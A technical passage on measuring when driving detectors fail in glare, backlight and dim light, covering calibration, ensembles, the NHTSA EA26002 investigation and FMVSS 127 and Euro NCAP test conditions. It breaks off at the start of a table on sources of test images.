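Average brightness cannot measure backlight. On a scale of 0 to 255, an evenly lit street with every pixel near 100 has about the same average as a backlit street with 40% of its pixels at 235 and the rest at 10. Automatic exposure makes the average even less informative because it pulls the average of every scene towards the same value.

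Average brightness also doesn't show where the bright light is. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested the effect of the light's position on driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. The study added the same artificial glare to 688 scenes, either on top of the hazard or elsewhere in the image, so the average brightness should have been about the same in both versions.

| Condition | Planned path collides | Path comes within 2 m of the hazard |
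|---|---|---|
| No glare | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| Moderate glare away from the hazard | 15.7% | 10.6% |
| Moderate glare on the hazard | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Severe glare on the hazard | 20.9% | 18.5% |

A second run without glare gave 16.0% collisions, so chance variation between runs was small. Glare on the hazard raised the collision rate by about a quarter, while the same glare away from the hazard did no measurable harm. These models are not object detectors, but a detector also needs the pixels on and around the object, so the glare's position probably matters at least as much for a detector.

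Three other quantities are more useful to a tester:

| Quantity | How to get it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sun angle: height above the horizon, and bearing relative to the camera | Date, time, position and heading | Clouds or buildings may block the sun |
| Contrast: brightness of the background divided by that of the object | Unprocessed pixel values just outside and inside the true box | Too low if the background clips or the lens scatters light |
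| Share of clipped pixels | Count the pixels at the top of the scale | Depends on the exposure, and leaves out their position |

In the worked example, the true contrast between sky and coat is 1,000, but the lens adds 10 counts, which reduces the contrast in the image to about 290. A tester who needs the true figure has to measure it at the scene with a luminance meter. The share of clipped pixels is more informative if the tester also counts them separately around each labelled object.

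Sun angle is the easiest of the three to vary in a simulator. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied it and found that small changes in the sun's height can greatly affect a perception system. But the glare case it describes in detail also contains a stop sign with altered colours and texture. The sun in that case is at −10 degrees, which normally means below the horizon, so the scene may have tested darkness as much as glare.

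### Traffic signs in sun glare

For real images, the main early source is Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*. They went through some 40 hours of dashcam footage from around Orlando and extracted 2,157 images of traffic signs in sun glare. They then trained seven detectors in three ways: on LISA, an older collection of US signs without sun glare, on their own glare images, and on both. They tested every version on glare images. These are the mAP values in per cent, in the strict COCO variant:

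| Training images | Average of seven detectors | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA only | 19.4 | 10.0 | 31.2 |
| GLARE only | 39.6 | 34.6 | 45.2 |
| Both | 45.3 | 41.1 | 49.8 |

(The abstract gives 42.3 for the combined training, but the seven published scores average 45.3.)

Training on glare images doubled the average score, so those images must contain much information that a detector trained on clear images fails to use. But some of the gain has nothing to do with glare, because about half of the sign types appear in only one video. For those types, the training and test images come from the same drive and camera, and often show the same physical sign. Gray and colleagues also did not photograph the same signs without glare, so their figures don't measure how much accuracy the detectors lost to the sun.

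Among the detectors trained on LISA, the best scored three times as high as the worst. Starting from weights pretrained on COCO lowered the mAP of the LISA-trained YOLOv8 from 15.0 to 12.6.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of street datasets, found two further problems. The glare in these images is mostly in the sky, not on the signs, and each image has only one labelled sign, even where several are visible. Correctly detecting any of the others counts as a false alarm, which lowers the scores by an unknown amount. All seven detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so the table is better evidence that training data should include glare than of how well current detectors handle it.

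### Flashing lamps in the dark

The *PaniCar* videos of a car at nightfall show how glare and ambient light act together. The researchers filmed with a smartphone from five metres away, at ten light levels from 160,000 lux to 0. (The top reading may be too high, because direct sunlight normally gives less than that.) Detectors kept high scores while the car's emergency lamps were off. With the lamps flashing, the lowest score that Faster R-CNN gave the car was 0.95 in the brightest video and 0.59 in the darkest.

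The lamps were the same in every video. In daylight their flare adds little to the light the car reflects, but in darkness it makes up most of the signal. The effect of the flare therefore depends on how bright the lamps are relative to the light on the car, much as contrast matters for a backlit pedestrian. Neither a lux reading nor the power of the lamps is enough on its own to predict that effect.

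Scores fell further in footage from other cameras. The researchers filmed a Honda Civic with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lamps off and 15 with them on. Detectors' scores for the Civic held steady above 0.9 while the lamps were off, but those from YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD repeatedly fell below 0.4 once the lamps were flashing. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lamps off and 0.03 with them on, which is so low that almost any cut-off would discard the box.

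The researchers checked that the lamps were responsible by pointing a light sensor at a set of blue ones. The lamps pulsed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' scores fluctuated at the same rate. Object trackers, which link the boxes from successive frames, did not fill the gaps in detection. The type of lamp also mattered. With blue lamps, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames, while with red and blue lamps about 20% of its scores were below 0.4.

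The experiments used a few parked cars and publicly available detectors pretrained on COCO. The researchers had no access to the software that runs in a Tesla, and they warn that it may behave differently.

### Gaps in the evidence

There is less evidence on glare than on dim light, partly because testers can control lamps but not the position of the sun. For dim light, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested the automatic braking of three cars on a mannequin at a crosswalk with 0, 10 and 20 lux of light. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a study of the European crash-test programme's 2026 protocol, covered only environmental conditions that a proving ground can reproduce, namely night and visual clutter.

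Labelled images of glare are scarce too. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) includes a table of driving datasets with a column for glare, which it defines to include low sun and strong backlighting. MSU-4S and the A9-Dataset, for example, contain night and rain but no glare. *DRIVE-C* (2026) states that widely used collections such as KITTI and Waymo don't let testers systematically control the type or severity of a degradation, and it offers matched clean and degraded clips instead.

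For dim light, mAP has been measured at a series of electron counts. The closest equivalent for backlight is the four saturation levels in the modulo-imaging study, which did not vary how dark the object was against its background. Anyone who needs to know the level at which backlight becomes harmful will probably have to measure the whole curve.

### Investigation EA26002

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how these conditions affect cars on the road. In October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the last step before it either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

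The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The agency is examining six more incidents that may be related. The reduced-visibility conditions are sun glare, fog and airborne dust, but NHTSA does not report how many crashes involved each.

The alleged defect is in the system that should recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, this system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

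NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, put 24 requests to Tesla. Several concern exactly what a tester would want to know:

- How much time passes between an obstruction to vision coming into view and the system recognising it, and from then until the alert and the disengagement?
- Which visibility conditions can the system not recognise at all?
- At what maximum distance does it detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and at what severity did Tesla measure this?
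- How many glare, fog and dust images did Tesla use to train and test the warning system, and how many correct and false warnings did it give?

The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

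Tesla says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. When it closed its preliminary evaluation, NHTSA noted that Tesla had told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare. If the phrase means that the network reads raw sensor values instead of a processed image, this could preserve shadow detail that processing discards, but it could not restore clipped pixels or remove the noise from light scattered in the lens.

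Tesla also updated the warning system, starting work the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document and driver alerts (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article labelled as AI-generated and published by the Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录 on 5 December 2026, still described the investigation as under way and mentioned no recall.

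## Why confidence scores do not mark the point of failure

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it is harder than it looks to build systems that "know what they don't know", such as a car that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. The easiest way to apply this idea to a detector would be to watch its confidence scores and treat a fall as the harmful threshold. This needs no labelled images, and a car could do it while driving.

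### Where a score comes from

For each candidate box, the last layer of the network computes a raw number z for every class, the logit. It is a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers found in the image. Many detectors turn the logit into a score with the sigmoid function:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 to 0.90. Faster R-CNN instead uses the softmax function, which divides e^z for one class, where z is the logit, by the sum of e^z over all classes, including background.

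During training, the penalty for a box with confidence score s is −log s if the box is on a real object and −log(1 − s) if it is on background. Raising a real object's score from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing scores towards 0 and 1 even when the detector already classifies the box correctly. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) attributes detectors' tendency towards overconfidence partly to this penalty, which rewards picking the right class and produces accurate probabilities at best as a by-product.

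The penalty also covers only the training images. If none of them show dusk, nothing in training determines what the logit of a person at dusk should be, and the score is whatever the weighted sum happens to give. Weaker features often lower the score, but noise or flare can raise it by changing the features in a way that increases the weighted sum. Softmax scores also depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "bus" is 7 above the one for "train" and 12 above the one for background, the bus gets a score of 0.999, whether its own logit is 12 or 2.

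Roboticists have known for years that confidence scores are not probabilities. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* that a robot therefore cannot use the usual rules of probability to combine these scores with other sensor readings.

### Measuring calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the share of boxes that are right, so that about 70 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE. A tester sorts the boxes into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the precision in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of boxes:

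D-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − precision in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and n the total. In this invented example, a detector returns 200 boxes on noon images that contain 200 people:

| Scores | Boxes | Average score | Right | Precision | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 60 | 0.65 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
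| 0.75–1.00 | 100 | 0.90 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

The calibration error is 0.035, which is low. Recall, precision and F1 are all 0.71.

Now suppose that at dusk the detector returns half as many boxes in each row, and the same share of them are right. The detector now finds 71 people instead of 142, so recall is about 0.36 and F1 is 0.47, far below a requirement of 0.65. Someone watching the scores would not notice the drop, because the average score is still 0.725 and the calibration error is still 0.035.

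D-ECE also depends on the score cut-off. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024), which tested five detectors on COCO, the detector with the worst D-ECE at the usual cut-off of 0.3 had the best at 0.7. A very low cut-off can also make a detector look better calibrated than it is. If 1,000 boxes have a score of 0.01 and ten of them are right, the gap between their score and their precision is zero. If another 50 boxes have a score of 0.9 but only 30 are right, the total error is just 0.014, even though the scores of the boxes a car would act on are far too high.

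Calibration also depends on which detections count as correct. If a distant pedestrian is 4 pixels wide and 10 high, a box of the same size shifted 2 pixels sideways has an overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.33, so it counts as wrong at the usual minimum of 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared images from drones, argues that overlap is unreliable at such sizes and replaces it with a measure that does not depend on scale.

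### A train labelled as a bus

Confidence scores mislead, first, because a wrong detection can have a very high score. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly maps the conditions under which a detector meets its requirement, gives an example from a night scene in the ACDC collection. Faster R-CNN drew a box around a train with an excellent overlap of 0.917, but labelled the train a bus with a confidence score of 0.999.

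The detector's COCO training data included the class "train", so this was not an unfamiliar kind of object. No practical score cut-off would have removed the box. A car would probably still brake for the object, but its planner would be wrong if it predicted that the object could steer around an obstacle or stop within a bus's braking distance.

In the weather study by Mahin and colleagues, the precision of a Faster R-CNN on cars fell from 0.48 on clear days to 0.18 at night, so more than four in five of its "car" boxes at night were wrong. Its confidence scores differed from the share of correct boxes by 0.26 on average, and with precision that low, most of the difference is probably overconfidence.

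### A missed person has no score

The second problem is more serious for dim light. When the detector misses a pedestrian, it returns no box, so there is no confidence score to fall. Li and colleagues point out that this holds even for a perfectly calibrated detector, because calibration describes only the boxes it returns.

In *A Task-Driven Feedback Imager with Uncertainty Driven Hybrid Control*, Mudassar, Saha and colleagues (2021) measured uncertainty with class entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each class. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 if both have a probability of 0.5 and 0.06 if one has 0.99. The researchers added increasing noise to the images given to a small detector. At first, accuracy fell and entropy rose, by 83% at one noise level. With more noise, entropy dropped again because the detector had stopped returning boxes. In a poorly lit video, entropy also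 fell to its minimum whenever the detector found nothing. The researchers concluded that such estimates are unsuitable for missed objects.

An alarm based on entropy could therefore go off as the light fades and then stop once it is too dark for the detector to find anything. Counting boxes doesn't solve the problem, because an empty street also produces no boxes.

A detector normally gives no probability that a region without boxes is empty. It treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background during training, and Riedlinger and colleagues consider the lack of such a probability a major safety gap in automated driving. Their alternative model predicts a density of objects over the whole image. If the density adds up to Λ over some region, such as the road ahead, the probability that the region contains no object centre is:

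P(empty) = e^(−Λ)

With Λ = 0.1, the probability that the road is empty is about 90%. The model was well calibrated on street, indoor and drone images, and it detected objects about as well as standard detectors. This approach addresses the right question, but the network still learns the density from its training images. If those images were taken in daylight, it could predict a density near zero for a dark road with a person on it.

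### Calibration from day to night

Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error on the same detectors and images for which they reported the losses at night:

| Detector | Error, clear day | Error, rain | Error, night | Loss of mAP50, rain | Loss of mAP50, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 29% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 25% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 24% | 54% |
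| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.256 | 19% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.548 | 0.579 | 35% | 63% |

All three YOLO detectors became slightly better calibrated at night while losing more than half of their mAP50. This resembles the invented dusk example, though a flood of correctly low-scored boxes may also be keeping their errors small. Faster R-CNN was worse calibrated in rain than at night, even though night cost it far more accuracy. Calibration error therefore does not even rank the conditions by how harmful they are. (DETR's mAP50 was only 0.28 on clear days, so its figures are weak evidence about well-trained detectors of that type.)

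Other changes in the data also have mixed effects. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) trained detectors on BDD100K street images and found that their class probabilities were more decisive but worse calibrated on KITTI. For image classifiers, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a calibration error of 1.5% on digits from the training collections and 16.2% on digits from another collection. According to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector can become overconfident or underconfident when the data change, and its calibration error can vary by class, object size and position in the image.

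### What recalibration repairs

A developer can correct a detector's scores after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before computing the score. With T = 2, a logit of 2.2 becomes 1.1, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a curve from the old score to the observed share of correct boxes, requiring only that the curve never goes down.

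Both work well on images like those used to fit them. Kuzucu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to a transformer-based detector on COCO. It lowered D-ECE from 12.8% to 1.3% when fitted on other COCO images, but raised it from 12.8% to 14.2% when fitted on Objects365, another large collection of photographs. Average precision was 44.1% in both cases and without isotonic regression.

A correction fitted in daylight can fail at dusk because it adjusts the scores in every image the same way. If boxes with a logit of 2.2 are right 75% of the time by day and 50% of the time at dusk, a temperature of 2 gives them a score of 0.75 in both. A correction can also increase confidence in wrong answers. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings because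 the fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushed scores towards 0 or 1.

But sometimes a correction transfers fairly well. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites results from Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression lowered calibration error on street scenes with artificial fog from 18.5% to 10.0%. This error measure also accounts for box position. Boxes were still placed less accurately in the fog.

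*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction depend on the input. Its method estimates how closely a candidate object's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects, then adjusts the temperature for that candidate. The resemblance declined as image brightness became more extreme, and the method gave better calibration than fixed corrections on both familiar and shifted data. It makes the score of a doubtful box more accurate, but the detector still misses a pedestrian for whom it has no usable candidate.

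Recalibrating confidence scores cannot improve recall beyond what moving the score cut-off can achieve. Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression puts a lower-scored box above a higher-scored one, so applying a cut-off to corrected scores is equivalent to applying a different cut-off to the original ones. Taylor and colleagues chose a cut-off for YOLOv8x on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. With the same cut-off, the detector missed 28–36% at night. Cut-offs chosen separately for night brought this back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Across their data, 11–18% of objects had no matching box even at a cut-off of 0.001.

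Given these figures, many missed objects probably do affect the low scores, but too weakly to be distinguished from background. Taylor and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania in which a Faster R-CNN was moved from one driving dataset to another. With cut-offs tuned on the first dataset, it missed 58% of objects in the second, while only 13% of its boxes were wrong. Most of its errors were therefore missed objects, which box scores cannot reveal.

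### Ensembles and dropout sampling

Researchers who favour uncertainty estimates can fairly reply that a single score is a poor estimate, and that a detector should instead produce several outputs for comparison. An ensemble runs several separately trained models on the same image. Dropout sampling runs one model many times, each time switching off a random selection of its neurons. Large differences between the outputs indicate that the result depends on randomness in training or on a few neurons, which is more likely for an unfamiliar image.

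Uncertainty measured over repeated dropout passes does help identify false boxes. Mudassar and colleagues ran 40 passes per image, and on clean images the uncertainty was 64% lower for correct boxes than for false ones. False boxes also had higher uncertainty at every noise level tested.

Using a box's uncertainty as well as its score can recover some missed objects, provided that the detector produced a box and then discarded it. In the same study, a camera switched parts of its image between colour and infrared. Misses fell from 17,087 to 16,816, or by under 2%, when the camera also kept watching places with low-scoring but uncertain boxes and ignored high-scoring boxes that were very uncertain. About three quarters of all objects were still missed.

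Dropout sampling is also slow. One pass took 26.6 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, so 40 full passes would take about a second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 15 metres in that time. Reusing the early layers would make sampling faster, but Mudassar and colleagues still called the computation prohibitive.

### Five detectors approach a stop sign

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a 2026 study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested an ensemble of YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. A simulated car drove towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. At each distance, the researchers took the mean and standard deviation of the five models' scores for the sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's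 stopping distance on a dry road.

The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. Disagreement grew with fog, a low sun, rain and objects in front of the sign. The lowest sun was again below the horizon, so the low-sun result is better evidence about darkness than about glare.

Disagreement between the models also gave a useful signal in a real test at 10 miles per hour, with a person partly hiding the sign. The mean confidence had been above 0.75 since about 28 metres. At 10 metres it fell from about 0.85 to 0.15, and the spread between the models widened sharply. The mean recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres.

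At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the partly hidden sign. From 39 metres away to the stopping distance of about 19, their mean confidence and the spread of their scores were both close to zero. The mean passed 0.75 only just before 13 metres, too late for a comfortable stop. The researchers call a low mean with a low spread systemic failure. It also occurred in clear simulated weather with a sign whose colour, contrast and texture they had altered. As the car approached that sign, the mean dropped from about 0.65 to 0.15 and the models increasingly agreed.

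The arithmetic makes this unavoidable:

| Scores of the five detectors | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement is greatest when some detectors find the sign and others do not. As light fades, it should therefore rise near the harmful threshold of the weaker detectors and disappear once the light is too poor for all of them, much as entropy did in the noise experiment. If a car starts its journey in darkness, its detectors might never disagree.

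The researchers could recognise systemic failure because they knew a sign was there. A car with an up-to-date map might know this too, but the map would not show pedestrians, and five zeros are also the correct output for an empty road.

Adding more models helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If five detectors each missed 30% of pedestrians independently, all five would miss the same pedestrian only 0.24% of the time. But the five in the NIST study had all trained on COCO, so they probably shared its gaps, and they all received the same image. If the camera collected too few photons from a dark coat to distinguish it from the hedge, combining the detectors' outputs can't recover the difference. Some run-time monitors therefore check the image itself for problems instead of relying on the boxes.

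## Specifying the condition, the requirement and the test images

Because a missed pedestrian has no confidence score, the company can find its harmful threshold only by running the detector on images in which it already knows where the people are. Before the first run, it has to choose a scale for the light, a requirement and a source of images. Each choice can change the measured threshold by a factor of ten for the same detector.

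### A scale for the light

Lux at the object is the obvious scale for dim light, because light meters are cheap and the company can write a lux level straight into its operational design domain. The tester should hold the meter at the pedestrian's position and point it at the camera, because the reading depends on where the meter is and which way it faces. When the sun is 10° above the horizon, a vertical surface facing it gets 5.7 times as much direct sunlight as the ground (cos 10° / sin 10°), and a vertical surface facing away gets none. A meter lying on the road gives the same reading whether the car is driving towards the sun or away from it, although the camera faces the pedestrian's shaded side in the first case and the sunlit side in the second.

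Headlamps further complicate the light reading. A beam of 10,000 candela puts 10,000 / d² lux on a pedestrian d metres away, which is 100 lux at 10 metres, 11 at 30 and 4 at 50. A full moon gives only about 0.2 lux, so on an unlit road nearly all the light on the pedestrian comes from the car. The condition then has to include the distance and type of lamp as well as the ambient level.

For backlight, the sun's elevation and its bearing relative to the car are more useful, because the company can compute both years ahead. The tester also needs to measure the contrast at the object, in case something blocks the sun.

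A tester can compute image statistics, such as the share of clipped pixels, without a light meter, and they already include the effects of the lens and the exposure. This makes them convenient in a moving car, but they are hard to use for planning because nobody can forecast the pixel values of a street at a given time. The number of electrons per pixel on the object is the best of these statistics for dim light, because a tester who knows the lens, pixel size and exposure time can convert it to lux.

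### Why an editing setting is not a light level

The easiest scale to use is the darkening setting of an image editor. The tester darkens the images by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and notes where the detector fails. In the racing experiment, Fursa and colleagues found that a setting of 0.78 gave their detector the same mAP on simulated images as on real images at sunset, but this match alone does not show that 0.78 reproduces sunset light.

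The setting multiplies every stored pixel value by 0.22. In a raw image, pixel values are proportional to light, so the result corresponds to 22% of the original light. An ordinary photograph stores roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2. Multiplying those values by 0.22 corresponds to 0.22^2.2 of the light, or 3.6%. The same setting can therefore represent very different scenes:

| Light in the original scene | Darkened raw image | Darkened ordinary photograph |
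|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lux | 2,200 lux | 360 lux |
| 1,000 lux | 220 lux | 36 lux |

Few image collections record the light level, so the tester often doesn't know which row applies. A real camera would also compensate for the loss of light with a longer exposure or more gain, so its image at 220 lux might be as bright as its image at 1,000 lux.

Fursa and colleagues matched a setting to real light by comparing the detector's mAP on edited and real images, so the match holds only for that detector. If they retrained it on dark images, its scores on real sunset images and on images darkened by 0.78 would probably both rise, but there is no reason to expect them to rise equally. The method also needs labelled images from real dusk, which most people who edit images are trying to avoid collecting.

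Matching a physical quantity is more durable because the result still holds if the company changes detectors. The tester can photograph a grey card at several measured light levels, then adjust the edit until the card's pixels have the same average and noise as in the real photographs. Each setting then corresponds to a lux level for that camera.

### Light levels in official tests

Official tests of automatic emergency braking specify lighting by lux and sun angle. The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which most new light vehicles must meet from 1 September 2029. The conditions below come from eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (the government's online text, as of 6 August 2026) and version 1.2 of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026).

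| Condition | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux | More than 2,000 lux, without strong shadows |
| Darkness | At most 0.2 lux, with lower and upper beams in separate tests | Street lighting for crossing pedestrians, none for those walking along the road |
| Driving towards or away from the sun | Not if the sun is under 15° high and within 25° of the car's line of travel | Not in direct sunlight |
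| Low sun as a test condition | None | Manufacturer's own road data |
| Oncoming headlamps | None | Track test on request |

The US rule requires no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a gap that includes the 40 to 100 lux band in which the company's detector starts to fail. Euro NCAP's night crossing tests fall within this gap because they take place under street lighting. Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) covers that lighting and refers to the European road-lighting standard EN 13201. Euro NCAP also tests an adult running from the far side and a child stepping out from behind parked cars at night, whereas the US rule tests both only in daylight.

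The sun-angle limit excludes a lot of ordinary driving. At a latitude of 40° at the equinox, the sun is below 15° for about 80 minutes after sunrise and 80 minutes before sunset. In Berlin at the winter solstice, it stays below 15° all day. Excluding those hours makes tests easier to repeat, but a car can pass every test without being tested with a pedestrian in front of a low sun.

Neither organisation lets the test car pass under a bridge or similar structure, so their tests also omit backlit cases such as a pedestrian at the bright end of an underpass.

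Euro NCAP has included low sun in its rating since January 2026, as one of the "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard tests. For sun glare, the manufacturer must show with data from real driving that the system remains available, meaning that it can still detect and classify objects. There is no track test for this. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that some loss of performance is acceptable as long as the function keeps operating. Without a figure for the acceptable loss or a scale for the glare, this evidence can't be used to determine the level at which glare becomes harmful. It also has little effect on the rating, since all 13 layers together share 6 of the 60 points for frontal collisions.

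The closest thing to a staged backlight test is in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026). At night, a stationary car in the next lane faces the approaching camera with its low beams on, and a pedestrian dummy crosses 1.5 to 2.5 metres in front of that car. A dummy coming from the far side passes directly between the headlamps and the camera. The laboratory may run this test if Euro NCAP asks for it.

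### An absolute level or a permitted drop

The US rule sets an absolute requirement that the car must not touch the dummy. The company's requirement of an F1 of at least 0.65 is also absolute. Absolute requirements make detectors easy to compare, once someone has justified the number.

The alternative is to limit how far performance may fall from its level in good conditions. Enlil, a method that Langford developed for predicting a detector's behaviour in adverse conditions, works this way. It starts from an operating specification, in which the developer states which parameters of the condition can vary and over what range. It then assigns each instance of the condition to one of three categories:

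- recall over all objects falls by more than 5%
- recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%
- neither happens, which counts as success

The stricter limit for pedestrians reflects what a miss can cost. In this invented example, the company applies both Enlil's categories and its own requirement to one detector, whose precision is 0.78 throughout:

| Light | Recall, all objects | Recall, pedestrians | F1 | Enlil's category | F1 at least 0.65 |
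|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lux | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | Baseline | Pass |
| 1,000 lux | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | Pedestrian recall down | Pass |
| 100 lux | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.76 | Both down | Pass |
| 40 lux | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.62 | Both down | Fail |

The harmful threshold is above 1,000 lux under Enlil's limits and between 40 and 100 lux under the F1 requirement. Neither threshold is wrong, but other people can't use a reported threshold unless the report also gives its requirement.

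A tester who adopts such limits has to decide which category takes priority when both kinds of recall fall too far, as they do at 100 lux, and whether "5%" means five percentage points or 5% of the original value. For the detector with a recall of 88% on KITTI, the limit would be 83% under the first reading and 83.6% under the second.

The main weakness of a permitted drop is that it favours detectors with a poor baseline. A detector that finds 40% of objects in daylight and 39% at dusk passes, while one that falls from 95% to 89% fails, even though it is far safer at dusk. A permitted drop helps isolate the effect of the light, but the company should combine it with an absolute minimum before calling any light level safe.

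Euro NCAP uses both kinds of limit when it checks its robustness layers on the track. When there is extra street furniture beside a turning car's path, the car must do at least as well as in the standard test. With oncoming headlamps, it only has to avoid the worst band of results. In a 60 km/h test, that band covers impact speeds above 30 km/h, so a car that hits the dummy at 30 km/h still meets the condition.

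### Human performance and the whole system

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) argue in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They collected answers from about 2,000 people on images altered in eight ways and used them to estimate how much visual change people can tolerate. Up to that limit, a model's accuracy must not fall below its accuracy on the original images, and its answers must stay the same, whether or not the original answers were right. They checked 13 pretrained image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had not detected.

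This approach helps distinguish a weak detector, like the one that missed visible cones on the racing track, from a camera that no longer records enough information.

But human performance isn't a safety limit. Once the image is too dark for people, a human-referenced requirement sets no standard for the detector, although the pedestrian is still on the road. The result also depends on viewing conditions, because people find more with a brighter screen or a longer look. The limit is an amount of visual change, so the company still has to convert it to lux. Hu and colleagues studied classification, where a person names what is in the image. Finding every pedestrian in a street scene is a harder task and would need its own human data.

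A requirement can also apply to the car's behaviour instead of the detector's output. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, assign a cost C to each control decision and look for every shift in the input at which the average cost stays below a limit c:

S = { ε : E[C(f(p_ε(x)))] < c }

Here x is the original input, p_ε shifts it by an amount ε, f is the whole chain from input to control command, and E is the average over inputs. If ε is the loss of light, the edge of S is the harmful threshold for the whole car. Deglurkar and colleagues use the size of S to compare designs, since a more robust system tolerates a larger set of shifts.

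Average cost can fail to distinguish rare, severe failures from frequent, minor ones. Suppose a collision costs 100 and needless braking costs 1. In 1,000 approaches, one car has 2 collisions and brakes needlessly 100 times, while another has no collisions and brakes needlessly 300 times. Both have an average cost of 0.3. The same paper also uses a requirement of the form P(C > c) < α, which limits how often the cost exceeds c. With c = 50 and α = 0.001, the first car fails and the second passes.

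This is closer than F1 to what the company cares about, but the tester has to run the planner and the brakes as well as the detector, and somebody has to assign a value to each outcome.

### Five sources of test images

A tester can record images on real roads, stage scenes on a track, edit existing photographs, render scenes in a simulator or have a generative model produce them. They differ mainly in these respects:

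| Source | What the tester controls | Labels | What is physically wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
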